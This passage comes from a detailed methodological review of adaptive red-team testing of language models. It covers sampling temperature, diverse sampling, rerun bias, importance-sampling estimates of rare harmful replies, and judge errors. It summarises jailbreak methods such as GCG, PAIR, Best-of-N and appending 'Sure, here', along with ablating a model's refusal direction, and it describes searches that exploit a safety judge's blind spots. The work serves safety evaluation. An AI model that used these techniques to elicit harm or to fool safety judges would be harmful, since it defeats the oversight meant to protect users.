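They used a different judge, so the 0.83 and the 0.88 aren't strictly comparable. The 0.83 also isn't a good estimate of how often the model can be made to do harm, because some of the 160 prompts are harmless, including one that asks for tips on using adult dating apps. But the comparison suggests that much of the success credited to the attack methods came from the number of attempts.

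### Studies in which temperature lowered measured safety

Several other studies found that models became less safe as the temperature rose, though they counted failures in different ways.

Jiang and colleagues found that as the temperature rose to 1.2, the share of prompts to which a 7-billion-parameter version of R1 gave five safe responses out of five fell from 30% to below 20%, so the any-of-5 failure rate rose from 70% to over 80%. That rate can rise even if the model is no more likely to fail on a single response. Changing top-p and top-k made little difference.

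In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two small R1 models they had trained to refuse harmful requests before starting to reason. The attack success rate rose with temperature, especially above 0.8 on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to get past safeguards. Top-p and top-k had a milder effect. Chen and colleagues don't say how many responses they drew per prompt, so it is unclear whether this is the success rate for a single attempt.

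Their use of GPT-4o-mini as the judge for this analysis adds some doubt, because it had the lowest precision (77%) in their own comparison of four judges. That comparison measured precision against the four judges' majority verdict, not human review. If replies became less coherent at high temperatures, some of the increase could be garbled text that GPT-4o-mini mistook for compliance.

Fraser and colleagues measured the one-shot rate directly. They ran 440 unsafe requests on small Llama and Mistral models, before and after fine-tuning, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The Llama models' average compliance rate was always higher at 0.7. Temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral models. But the Llama results varied so much between fine-tuning runs that a researcher with only one run at each temperature might have reached the opposite conclusion.

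In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) drew 100 responses per prompt from a small Gemma model at each temperature. At temperature 0, 5.5% of responses failed, rising to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. These rates are averages over single responses, so the number of draws can't have inflated them. However, Broadwater counts incoherent answers as failures as well as harmful ones, and a higher temperature would probably produce more incoherent answers.

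Temperature therefore seems to have a modest effect on the one-shot rate of some models and little or none on others. The large increases come mostly from counting a prompt as a failure if any of its many samples fails. None of these studies establishes how the largest current models respond to temperature, since most of the targets were small open-weight models.

### Letting the results choose the setting

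An adaptive loop can treat the sampling settings like any other feature of a test, trying several and moving its budget to those with the most flagged failures. It can then count a prompt as failed if it fails at any setting, which is similar to an any-of-K rate, or report the failure rate at the single setting with the most failures overall.

Choosing the highest result biases the second figure upwards, even though it looks like an ordinary one-shot rate. If an evaluator tries 49 settings on 100 prompts, drawing one response per prompt at each setting, and every prompt has a 20% chance of failing whatever the setting, the highest measured failure rate will be about 29% by chance alone.

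The remedy is to choose the setting on one set of prompts and measure the failure rate on another. In this example, the second measurement would average 20%. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise separate rates measured on the prompts used to develop an attack from rates measured on new prompts.

### Searching for varied responses

Drawing hundreds of responses is wasteful if nearly all of them are the same refusal. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, tried to reduce this waste by abandoning repetitive responses early. Their method, Progressive Diverse Population Sampling, works as follows when the aim is to end up with 64 responses:

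1. The target writes 1,024 openings to its reply, each 64 tokens long.
2. The program keeps 256 openings that differ from one another in meaning but are still fairly probable as text.
3. The target extends these by another 64 tokens, and the program keeps 64 of them by the same rule.
4. The target finishes the remaining 64 replies.

At each selection, the program looks for the group A that maximises

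average quality of the replies in A + λ × average distance between pairs of replies in A

Quality is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the target gave to the tokens, which penalises gibberish. Distance is the difference between the target's internal representations of two replies. The weight λ, set to 64, controls how much variety counts. Finding the best group exactly would take too long, so the program adds one reply at a time, each time choosing the one that improves the total most.

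The method relies on refusals resembling each other and differing from harmful answers. The two kinds of reply mostly formed separate clusters in the examples plotted by Hajra and colleagues. They considered adding a judge's score to the selection but left it out, partly because the search would then miss the same failures as the judge. The method therefore adapts to the target's partial replies but not to the judge's verdicts.

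The tests covered four models from the Llama 2 and Qwen families and four sets of 100 harmful prompts. Averaged over these 16 combinations, the any-of-64 rate for the selected replies was 96%, almost the same as for all 1,024 replies drawn independently, compared with 70% for 64 independent replies. In timing tests on two of the models, selecting 64 replies took 8% to 29% of the time needed for 1,024, with the largest reduction for long replies.

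However, the method uses more compute than the 64 independent responses it is compared with. For replies of 512 tokens, it generates about 106,000 tokens per prompt, enough for 208 complete replies. A version that ends with 16 replies generates enough tokens for 184. That version had a success rate of 83%, compared with 45% for 16 independent responses and 70% for 64. It is unclear whether the 16 selected replies would beat 184 independent ones. The method more certainly reduces the work of judging, because a judge or a human reviewer has to read only 16 or 64 replies instead of about 200.

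On Llama 2 7B with a prompt set called AdvBench, the 64 selected replies contained a failure for 81% of prompts, while the 1,024 independent replies contained one for 73%. A selection from 1,024 draws can't, on average, contain a failure more often than the full set does, so the difference must come from chance or from something that differed between the runs.

Hajra and colleagues also argue that sampling finds more failures than rewriting the prompt. On Qwen2.5 7B, GCG succeeded 48% of the time and PAIR, which uses a language model to rewrite the prompt, 29%. Sixteen independent responses to the original prompts reached 49%, and sixteen selected responses reached 71%. As in the 2023 study, this compares one response with many, so the running times are more informative. The prompt attacks took longer, so sampling looks like the quicker way to find failures on this model. Drawing more responses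 to the prompts written by GCG and two other attacks also raised those attacks' success rates.

Sampling alone worked less well on a larger model, Qwen3 32B. With 1,024 independent responses, it produced a failure on 56% of the AdvBench prompts, and with 64 responses selected for variety, on 43%. Adding "Sure, here" to the end of each prompt made failures so common that selecting for variety hardly helped. The rate rose to 100% for 64 selected responses and 99% for 64 independent ones.

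A single classifier judged all these responses, and Hajra and colleagues report no human check. The lack of a check matters more as the number of responses grows, because each one is another chance for a false alarm. Searching for variety may also favour strange text, despite the quality term. The sample replies they publish to show the method's variety include a nearly meaningless passage about "cryptograms of passphrase salts".

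### Which prompts deserve more runs

An evaluator can also save effort by giving extra draws only to the prompts most likely to need them. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 safety prompts on two small models, first with 5 responses per prompt and then, in a separate run, with 150:

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
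| Failure rate per response, 5 draws | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate per response, 150 draws | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure, 5 draws | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 draws | 1,554 | 290 |

Five draws per prompt were enough to estimate the overall failure rate but missed at least half of the prompts that could fail. The result also corrects a claim in Broadwater's earlier paper that the failure rate per response rises with the number of draws before levelling off. More draws make the estimate of that rate more precise without raising it, but they do increase the number of prompts with at least one failure.

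For Qwen, 4,923 prompts had no failure in the first run, and 790 of these failed at least once in the second. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier to predict which ones would fail, using the wording and meaning of the prompts and the results of the first five draws. They scored each prompt with a version of the classifier that was not trained on any prompt with the same underlying intent.

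The 10% of prompts that the classifier ranked as riskiest contained 25.4% of the hidden failures on Qwen and 18.7% on Gemma, compared with 10% for a random selection of the same size. A much simpler method, ranking prompts by their similarity to the five closest prompts that had already failed, did almost as well on Qwen. It found 2.40 times as many hidden failures as random selection, while the classifier found 2.54 times as many. An evaluator could therefore get most of the benefit without training a classifier.

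Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because it puts 150 draws into each of a few prompts, and each extra draw on a prompt adds less than the one before. For example, if ten prompts each fail one time in a hundred, 150 draws on one of them will expose 0.78 failing prompts on average, while spreading the same draws over all ten will expose 1.4. The gain is larger for prompts that fail more often. The ranking should therefore also have to beat an even spread of 15 extra draws per prompt. It may work best to give every prompt some extra draws and the riskiest prompts more. The evaluator could also stop testing a prompt as soon as it fails.

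Some of the hidden failures are probably the judge's mistakes. One of the researchers labelled 200 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with 81% of its flags. This is reasonable precision for single responses, but one false flag in 150 draws is enough for a prompt to count as a hidden failure.

### Do failures at unusual settings matter?

Whether a failure at temperature 2 matters depends partly on who can choose the temperature. Anyone running an open-weight model can set it to any value, so users could encounter a failure at any setting. In a chatbot, the company normally chooses the temperature. Companies that sell API access to a model can leave the temperature adjustable, restrict it or fix it, and they can change this with a new version. Evaluators should check the current documentation for the exact model before treating an unusual setting as realistic.

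Repeated sampling at a product's normal settings is relevant even if nobody can change those settings, because many users together draw many samples. If a prompt produces a harmful reply one time in 10,000 and users send it a million times, they will get about 100 harmful replies. Estimating such a low rate is harder than finding a single harmful reply.

A high temperature can also help find prompts worth testing at normal settings. Broadwater compares repeated sampling at several temperatures to accelerated stress testing in engineering, where harsh conditions make a part fail sooner. But a failure rate at temperature 2 can't simply be converted into one at temperature 1. In the spoon example with top-p at 0.8, the chatbot starts with "Yes" about 20% of the time at temperature 2 and never at temperature 1. The evaluator therefore needs to run the prompt again at the product's settings. If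 300 draws at those settings produce no failure, the failure rate is probably below 1%.

Developers may also want to use failures found at unusual settings as training data. Hajra and colleagues trained a model against its own unsafe replies and then measured its any-of-64 failure rate with ordinary sampling. The rate fell from 75% to 36% when the unsafe replies came from independent draws, and to 24% when they came from the search for variety. This suggests that varied failures make better training examples, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because Hajra and colleagues report only one result for each method, and the random seed alone can make a sizeable difference. In one of Fraser and colleagues' experiments, Llama models fine-tuned identically except for the seed had failure rates from 73% to 82%.

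## What failure counts from adaptive tests can and cannot measure

Even if the judge never made a mistake, the share of adaptive tests that fail would not be the failure rate in use, because adaptive testing favors questions that are likely to cause failures, and users don't choose their questions that way.

### The hit rate depends on the search

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a testing framework from Google DeepMind, treats finding failures and estimating a failure rate as separate problems and uses a different rule to choose tests for each. To find failures, it predicts which existing questions the target will get wrong, shows these to a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, and prompts it to write harder questions on a chosen topic. For comparison, Gemini 3 Pro also wrote questions without this guidance.

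These are the failure rates on questions that require combining several facts:

| Target model | Unguided questions (%) | Guided questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 20.5 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 15.2 | 44.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.3 | 33.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.3 | 24.6 |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 18.9 |

Neither column gives the models' true failure rates. Even their order differs between the columns, since Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst on the unguided questions and third worst on the guided ones. Failure rates also depend on which model writes the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 6.5% of the unguided questions written by Gemma 3 27B and 30.3% of those written by Gemini 3 Pro.

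Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate depends on the model and on how the tester looks for harm, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling method.

The same reasoning applies to a search that finds nothing. Suppose a search finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A safe model is then nine times as likely as an unsafe one to produce a clean result (90% against 10%), so a clean result is useful evidence of safety. If the search is so aggressive that it also finds a failure in 85% of safe models, a safe model is only 1.5 times as likely to produce a clean result (15% against 10%). Kaur concludes that testers can learn little about a method's value as evidence from a high attack success rate unless they also know how often the method succeeds against safe models.

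These percentages are illustrative, but an evaluator can estimate real ones by testing models with known faults. Gupta and colleagues did something similar with Bloom. They instructed models to show one of ten quirks and compared them with the same models without the instruction. Bloom clearly separated the instructed models from the ordinary ones for every quirk except self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the instructed one. This is encouraging for common behaviours, but it doesn't show that Bloom would detect a rare one.

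### Why failures disappear on a rerun

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 scenarios once, and each has a 30% chance of making the chatbot fail. The chatbot fails in about 30, and the evaluator saves those. On a rerun, it fails in only about nine of the 30, because each still has a 30% chance of causing a failure. It would also fail in about 21 of the 70 discarded scenarios.

This is regression to the mean, in which results selected for being extreme tend to be less extreme when repeated. If the developer had retrained the chatbot between the two runs without any effect, the failure rate on the saved scenarios would still have fallen from 100% to 30%.

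The size of the drop depends on how much the scenarios differ. If pᵢ is the chance that scenario i fails, then among scenarios that failed once:

expected failure rate on a rerun = (average of pᵢ²) / (average of pᵢ)

If every pᵢ is 0.3, this gives 30%. If 30 scenarios always fail and 70 never do, it gives 100%. If 20 scenarios fail 90% of the time and the other 80 fail 15% of the time, the first run still produces about 30 failures, and about 60% of them recur.

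Real scenarios seem to be a mixture. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 Bloom scenarios five times and compared each scenario's average score with the spread of its scores. Scenarios with a high or low average scored similarly each time, while those with a middling average varied most. Slightly altered versions of ten scenarios showed the same pattern.

This is partly arithmetic, because a scenario can't average close to 1 or 10 on a ten-point scale unless nearly all its scores are close to that end. A scenario could average 5 by scoring 5 every time, but the scores of most scenarios with middling averages varied. Small differences in the conversation could make those scores high or low. A single high score from such a scenario is therefore weak evidence that it will score high again.

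The remedy is to rerun a failing scenario before saving it as a test. If the evaluator keeps only scenarios that fail at least four of five reruns, a scenario with a 30% chance of failing per run is kept about 3% of the time, and one with a 90% chance about 92% of the time. Because the reruns determine which scenarios are saved, the saved set's failure rate should be measured in a separate run.

An unrepeated failure still counts as a discovery, and one that occurs in 30% of attempts is hardly rare.

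### Tests fitted to one model

An adaptive loop that targets one chatbot collects tests that this chatbot tends to fail. Another chatbot may do better on these tests because it has different weaknesses, even if it is no safer overall.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect with 18 language models and four sets of questions about language and common sense. They used a filter called AFLite, which takes one model as the adversary. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representation of the text, removes the questions that most of them answer correctly, and repeats this until few questions qualify for removal.

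The filtered sets were harder for nearly every model. On one set, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest adversaries, none scored above 45%. But the ranking of the models changed with the choice of adversary, partly because the scores after filtering were so close together that a few questions could move a model several places.

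Filtering also biased the rankings against the model used as the adversary. Apart from the weakest models, which were already at the bottom, models typically dropped several places when the filter used the same pretrained model, and none rose. Phang and colleagues trained the copies they tested separately from those used for filtering, so chance variation in one training run can't explain the drop. The copies seem to have shared weaknesses from their common pretraining.

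They saw signs of the same bias in questions people had written to fool a particular model. In one dataset, RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on the two rounds that targeted it, while most other models scored near chance.

The models in this study are small and old, and they chose between fixed answers instead of holding conversations, so the size of the effect probably won't carry over to current chatbots. The cause of the effect should still apply, because adaptive safety tests also select questions based on one model's errors.

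A fairer way to compare models is to run each one on the tests adapted to every model. Suppose chatbot A fails 60% of the tests adapted to A, and chatbot B fails 30% of them. A looks twice as bad. But an equally long search against B produces tests that B fails 55% of the time and A fails 35% of the time. On tests adapted to the other chatbot, A fails 35% and B fails 30%, so most of the apparent difference came from the choice of target. Phang and colleagues similarly advise testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary to measure how hard a test is.

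Even tests that don't target one model can give an unstable ranking. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how often they favoured themselves as judges, then repeated the ranking with different Bloom settings. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no agreement. It was 0.66 across different numbers of example transcripts, 0.63 across conversation lengths and 0.38 across levels of the evaluator's reasoning effort. With only four models, a value of 0.38 could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased under almost every setting, so that result is much more reliable than the order of the other three.

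### Recovering a rate from biased tests

Biased tests can still yield an unbiased failure rate if the evaluator knows how biased they are. The method is importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of test x in the situation of interest, such as ordinary use, and q(x) the probability that the search draws it. Let f(x) be 1 if the test fails and 0 if it passes. For n tests drawn from q:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

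Each failure gets less weight if the search drew that kind of test more often than it would occur in use, and more weight if the search drew it less often.

Suppose that 10% of the people who ask the chatbot about the spoon work in the wine trade. The chatbot agrees with 40% of them and with 2% of everyone else, so its failure rate in use is 5.8%. An adaptive test has learned to draw 80% of its simulated users from the trade. In 1,000 tests, the expected results are:

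| | Wine trade | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real users, p | 10% | 90% |
| Share of tests, q | 80% | 20% |
| Weight, p/q | 0.125 | 4.5 |
| Failures | 320 of 800 | 4 of 200 |
| Weighted failures | 40 | 18 |

The raw failure rate is 32.4%. The weighted failures add up to 58 in 1,000 tests, which gives the correct 5.8%.

The search found 324 failures, while 1,000 randomly chosen users would have produced about 58. Yet its estimate of the failure rate has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for the random sample, because four heavily weighted failures strongly affect the estimate. Drawing a third of the tests from the trade would reduce the standard error to about 0.6, so the search that finds the most failures does not give the most precise estimate of their rate.

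The method requires q(x) to be above zero for every test x that could both occur in use and fail. If the search had stopped testing people outside the trade, the estimate would be 4.0%, and the results would not show that this was 1.8 points too low.

Testing a group very little is also a problem. If only 1% of the tests came from outside the trade, each failure there would get a weight of 90. About four runs in five would find no failures in that group and give an estimate near 4%. Most of the others would find one and give about 13%. Almost every run would therefore give a wrong estimate, although the average over many runs would be right.

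A common safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the tests from p itself. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10.

Kim, Gu and colleagues built an adaptive loop with this safeguard in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026). They varied the names and numbers in school maths problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. The program begins with random versions, makes the values that appear in failures more likely, and repeats this for ten rounds. It then mixes random versions back in and computes the weighted failure rate. A version counts as a failure if the most common of several answers is wrong.

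The loop worked because the failures were concentrated. On one problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In the best case, the loop needed 156 times fewer tests than random sampling for an equally precise estimate, but most reductions were less than fivefold. The loop saved almost no tests on a problem that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got wrong 2.6% of the time, where failures were spread more evenly. These reductions also depend on choosing the best search size and sample size, which an evaluator wouldn't know beforehand.

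Kim and colleagues could compute the weights because their program drew each value with a known probability. Most adaptive safety tests don't have known probabilities. When a language model reads old transcripts and writes a new scenario, it is hard to say how probable that scenario was or how often real users would create the same situation. An evaluator can partly solve this problem by weighting broad features, such as the user's profession, if the loop chooses them with recorded probabilities and writes scenarios the same way for each choice. The evaluator still needs an estimate of each profession's share of real users, for example from usage logs.

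### Ten thousand replies to the same request

The weights are easier to compute when the request stays fixed and only the reply varies, because a language model assigns a probability to every text it could write. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to a particular request.

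They first sent 313 harmful requests, without any attempt to disguise them, to five open-weight models. This is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply:

| Model | One greedy reply (%) | 10,000 replies at temperature 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The increase in failed requests ranges from 6-fold to 60-fold. A request counts as failed if any of its K replies fails, so the increase shows how many requests can go wrong, not how often they do. The ranking of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B also reversed at around 1,000 replies per request. These figures are reliable only if the judge is almost perfect. With 10,000 replies per request, a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would count 63% of perfectly safe requests as failures.

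To estimate the probability for each request with fewer replies, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of the target:

1. They compared the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing.
2. They partly removed that direction while the model wrote, which made harmful replies more common.
3. They kept the unsafe version close to the original by blending the two models' word probabilities, or by letting the original take over after the first few words.
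4. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings expected to give the most stable estimates.
5. They drew replies from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary replies but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and invented facts on two of the models, and helped most where these were rare.

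The check becomes weak at the lowest probabilities. If a harmful reply occurs once in 10,000, the ordinary sample will contain about one, and the comparison leaves out requests whose sample contained none. Some published estimates are far lower, such as five in a trillion for Phi-4 on a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. No ordinary sample could confirm an estimate that low, and it could also mean that the unsafe version missed the ways the original would fail.

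That request also shows why testing one wording isn't enough. A paraphrase of it had an estimated probability of 0.15%. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request and treated the one with the highest estimate as the worst. For a subset of 100 requests, they then drew 100 ordinary replies to the original and to the worst paraphrase. On Llama 3.1 8B, 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst paraphrases produced at least one harmful reply. Because these were new draws, picking the highest of 25 estimates can't explain the gap.

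They also used the estimates to forecast the worst request among n new ones. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose probability of harm is at most τ, then:

probability that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 1% of requests exceed τ, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new requests will. Forecasts based on 30% of the paraphrases were accurate for the other 70%. But a random split puts paraphrases of the same request on both sides, which makes prediction easier than it would be for new subjects.

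The method needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed model. The tests covered only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. Yang, Mittal and colleagues point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) that the method also needs examples of the failure, which may be hard to get if the failure is rare. They instead retrain a copy of the model to make the failure more likely, with a penalty for differing too much from the original.

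They tested this method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. In the setting that was easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, even counting training. On GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates for such events fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average. This is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to detect a halving of the risk. The models were also tiny by current standards.

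Other approaches are at an earlier stage. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and use more of their computation on partial replies that seem to be heading towards the failure, so they don't need to build an unsafe version of the model. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that estimators of rare events can be systematically biased or collapse to zero, which an evaluator could mistake for safety.

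### Estimating a score from a few questions

ProEval reduces the number of tests in another way, by using the results of other models. If models that fail question 1 usually fail question 2 as well, the target model's result on question 1 helps predict its result on question 2. ProEval represents these relationships with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every question. ProEval picks the question that would most reduce the uncertainty about the average score, updates its predictions with the target's answer, and repeats. The final estimate is the average prediction over the whole benchmark.

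Huang and colleagues used 1% of each benchmark to estimate the error rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the distance from the full-benchmark result in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Random sample | ProEval with other models' results | ProEval with no earlier results on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 6.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Jigsaw | 5.3 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| DICES | 10.0 | 6.7 | 26.0 |
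| MMLU (law) | 6.3 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| StrategyQA | 6.2 | 1.1 | 13.4 |

When it could use other models' results, ProEval gave more accurate estimates than random sampling on all nine benchmarks in the study. It needed 8 to 65 times fewer questions than the competing methods to get within one percentage point of the true value. On a new benchmark, where it has no such results, it has to rely on similarities in the questions' wording, and in that setting it did worse than random sampling on three of the nine.

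The safety benchmarks among these, ToxicChat, Jigsaw and DICES, test whether a model's safety ratings agree with human ratings rather than whether the model itself behaves safely, so the savings may not carry over to simulated conversations.

Relying on other models is also risky if the target is unusual. Including results from dissimilar models raised the error by up to 100 times in one analysis. ProEval therefore groups models with similar results on other benchmarks and gives no estimate if the target's group has fewer than three members. This check could miss a model that resembles its predecessors on old benchmarks but has acquired a new fault, the case safety evaluators most need to detect.

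In ProEval's statistical model, how much a question reduces uncertainty doesn't depend on the answer, so an evaluator can choose all the questions in advance. ProEval's estimates need fewer questions because this fixed test set is well chosen. They don't depend on the part of ProEval that looks for failures, which does adapt to the target's answers.

### Matching the design to the purpose

Adaptive search is good for discovering failures. The useful result is a list of distinct failures and the budget spent finding them, while the share of tests that failed is of little interest.

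Developers also need regression tests, which check whether a change to a model has brought back an old failure or caused a new one. A fixed set works best for this. It should include both failures that recurred on reruns and scenarios the old model passed, since a set of only old failures can hardly show that anything got worse. Running the old and new models on the set at the same time, with several replies per scenario, keeps developers from mistaking regression to the mean for progress.

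Tests used to compare models should come from a source that favours none of them, such as a fixed set written without reference to their results or a pool of tests from equally long searches against each model. If the ranking changes when another model writes the scenarios or plays the user, the evaluator should report the change instead of picking one ranking.

Estimating the failure rate in ordinary use requires a random sample of that use, or weights that correct for how the test sample differs from it. Bloom's elicitation rate doesn't meet this requirement, because Bloom writes its scenarios to elicit the behaviour being tested. Random sampling is enough for common failures. Kaur calculates that an evaluator who sees no failures in 299 prompts can rule out a failure rate of 1% or higher with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 with the same confidence takes about 300,000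 prompts, and Kim and colleagues estimate that measuring such a rate to within about 10% takes ten million. For failures this rare, importance sampling is worth using if the evaluator can calculate the weights.

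## How adaptive testing comes to exploit the judge's errors

An adaptive loop has no direct information about real failures. It relies only on the judge's flags, so it moves towards whatever the judge flags most often. In the spoon example, one of the seven flagged conversations contained a correct answer that the judge had misread, and the update rule treated it like the other six. How much these mistakes matter depends on how often the judge makes them and, even more, on whether some tests cause them more often than others.

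### From flags to real failures

Let a be the target's true failure rate on a set of tests. Two error rates describe the judge. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of real failures that it flags, so it misses the remaining 1 − TPR. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it flags by mistake. Then:

flagged rate = TPR·a + FPR·(1 − a)

The first term is the rate of correctly flagged failures and the second is the rate of false alarms. Precision is the first term divided by the total:

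precision = TPR·a / (TPR·a + FPR·(1 − a))

Take a judge that catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe responses:

| True failure rate | Flagged rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.8% | 96% |
| 2% | 2.8% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 8% |

The judge is equally good in all three rows, but its flags become less reliable as the target gets safer because there are more safe responses to misjudge for every real failure. This is why the flags Arrieta and colleagues reviewed were less reliable on o3-mini than on DeepSeek-R1.

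A judge can also make two equally safe models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each fail half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's responses. Yet it flags 60% of the first model's responses and 46% of the second's. This happens if it catches 90% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its safe responses, but catches only 76% of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe responses.

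Real judges make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, an error they rarely made on other models. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, a 2026 paper on offensive AI, describes a population of small attacking models that evolved over generations. The judge counted one target's structured refusals as compliance, which made comparisons between the targets unreliable.

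### Errors that pile up and errors that a search finds

Running more tests alone produces more false alarms. Suppose a model never fails, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses. In 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, so the model's measured any-of-100 failure rate would be about 63%. This happens without any feedback, so a fixed test set with 100 draws per prompt has the same problem.

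Feedback also lets the loop search for the judge's errors. Suppose the loop can ask the chatbot two kinds of question. In trade questions, a professional claims that the spoon works, and the chatbot agrees 5% of the time. In history questions, the user asks why so many people believe in the spoon. The chatbot always explains the belief and adds that it is false, but the judge mistakes the explanation for agreement 20% of the time. For simplicity, assume the judge makes no mistakes on trade questions.

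The loop runs 200 tests per round, starting with 100 of each kind. It then divides each new round in proportion to the flags that each kind received in the round before. The expected results are:

| Round | Trade questions | History questions | Flagged rate | Real failures | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 12.5% | 5 | 20% |
| 2 | 40 | 160 | 17.0% | 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 12 | 188 | 19.1% | 0.6 | 2% |

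The flagged rate rises by half while real failures nearly disappear. Anyone who looked only at the flagged rate would think the search was working.

Testing the judge beforehand might not reveal the problem. If one in twenty safe responses in the validation set were to history questions, and the judge made mistakes only on those, its overall false positive rate would be just 1%. The loop would still find the history questions, where the rate is 20%.

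Adaptation can also raise precision. If the judge's error rates are the same on every test, the flagged rate equals FPR + (TPR − FPR)·a, where a is the true failure rate. As long as the judge does better than chance, the flagged rate rises with a, so the loop moves towards real failures. With the judge in the first table, moving from tests with a 2% failure rate to tests with a 20% failure rate raises precision from 65% to 96%. The loop moves towards the judge's errors instead when they are concentrated in certain tests and real failures are too rare to produce as many flags.

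When a testing loop selects for the judge's errors, the judge's false positive rate rises from round to round, whereas the rate stays the same when false alarms accumulate only because the judge scores more cases.

### A Coin Flip for Safety

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, examined judges under attack in unusual detail. They took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and used five methods to try to make four open-weight models comply. The models were Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen3 32B. Two of the methods were the prompt attacks GCG and PAIR. The others were:

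- **Direct prompting**, which sends the request unchanged and samples repeatedly.
- **Best-of-N**, which makes random changes to the characters of the request, tries up to 10,000 times and keeps the response that a judge considers most likely to be harmful.
- **GCG-REINFORCE**, which adds a judge's feedback to GCG's gradient-based search.

Schwinn and colleagues expected Best-of-N to accumulate false alarms through sheer numbers. They thought GCG-REINFORCE might go further and learn to trigger them.

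A judge called StrongREJECT scored every response from 0 to 1, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5. The labels ran from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or above counting as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired annotators to label another 4,272. The researchers reviewed 90 of the annotators' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts on whether a response was harmful.

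They then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier. The test used 2,746 of the labelled responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would score 50%. Many results were close to that. For example, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct prompting and 58% of the larger Gemma's.

Moving the judges' thresholds didn't solve the problem. AUROC is the chance that a judge scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GCG to 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE. These two methods differ mainly in whether a judge guides the search, so the drop is what one would expect if feedback steers a search towards responses that judges score incorrectly. This result covers only one judge and one target model.

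Schwinn and colleagues also followed several attacks as they progressed. Human-rated harm stayed roughly flat, and the responses did not become easier to judge. The researchers suggest that the attacks may be optimising for quirks of the judge instead of real harm.

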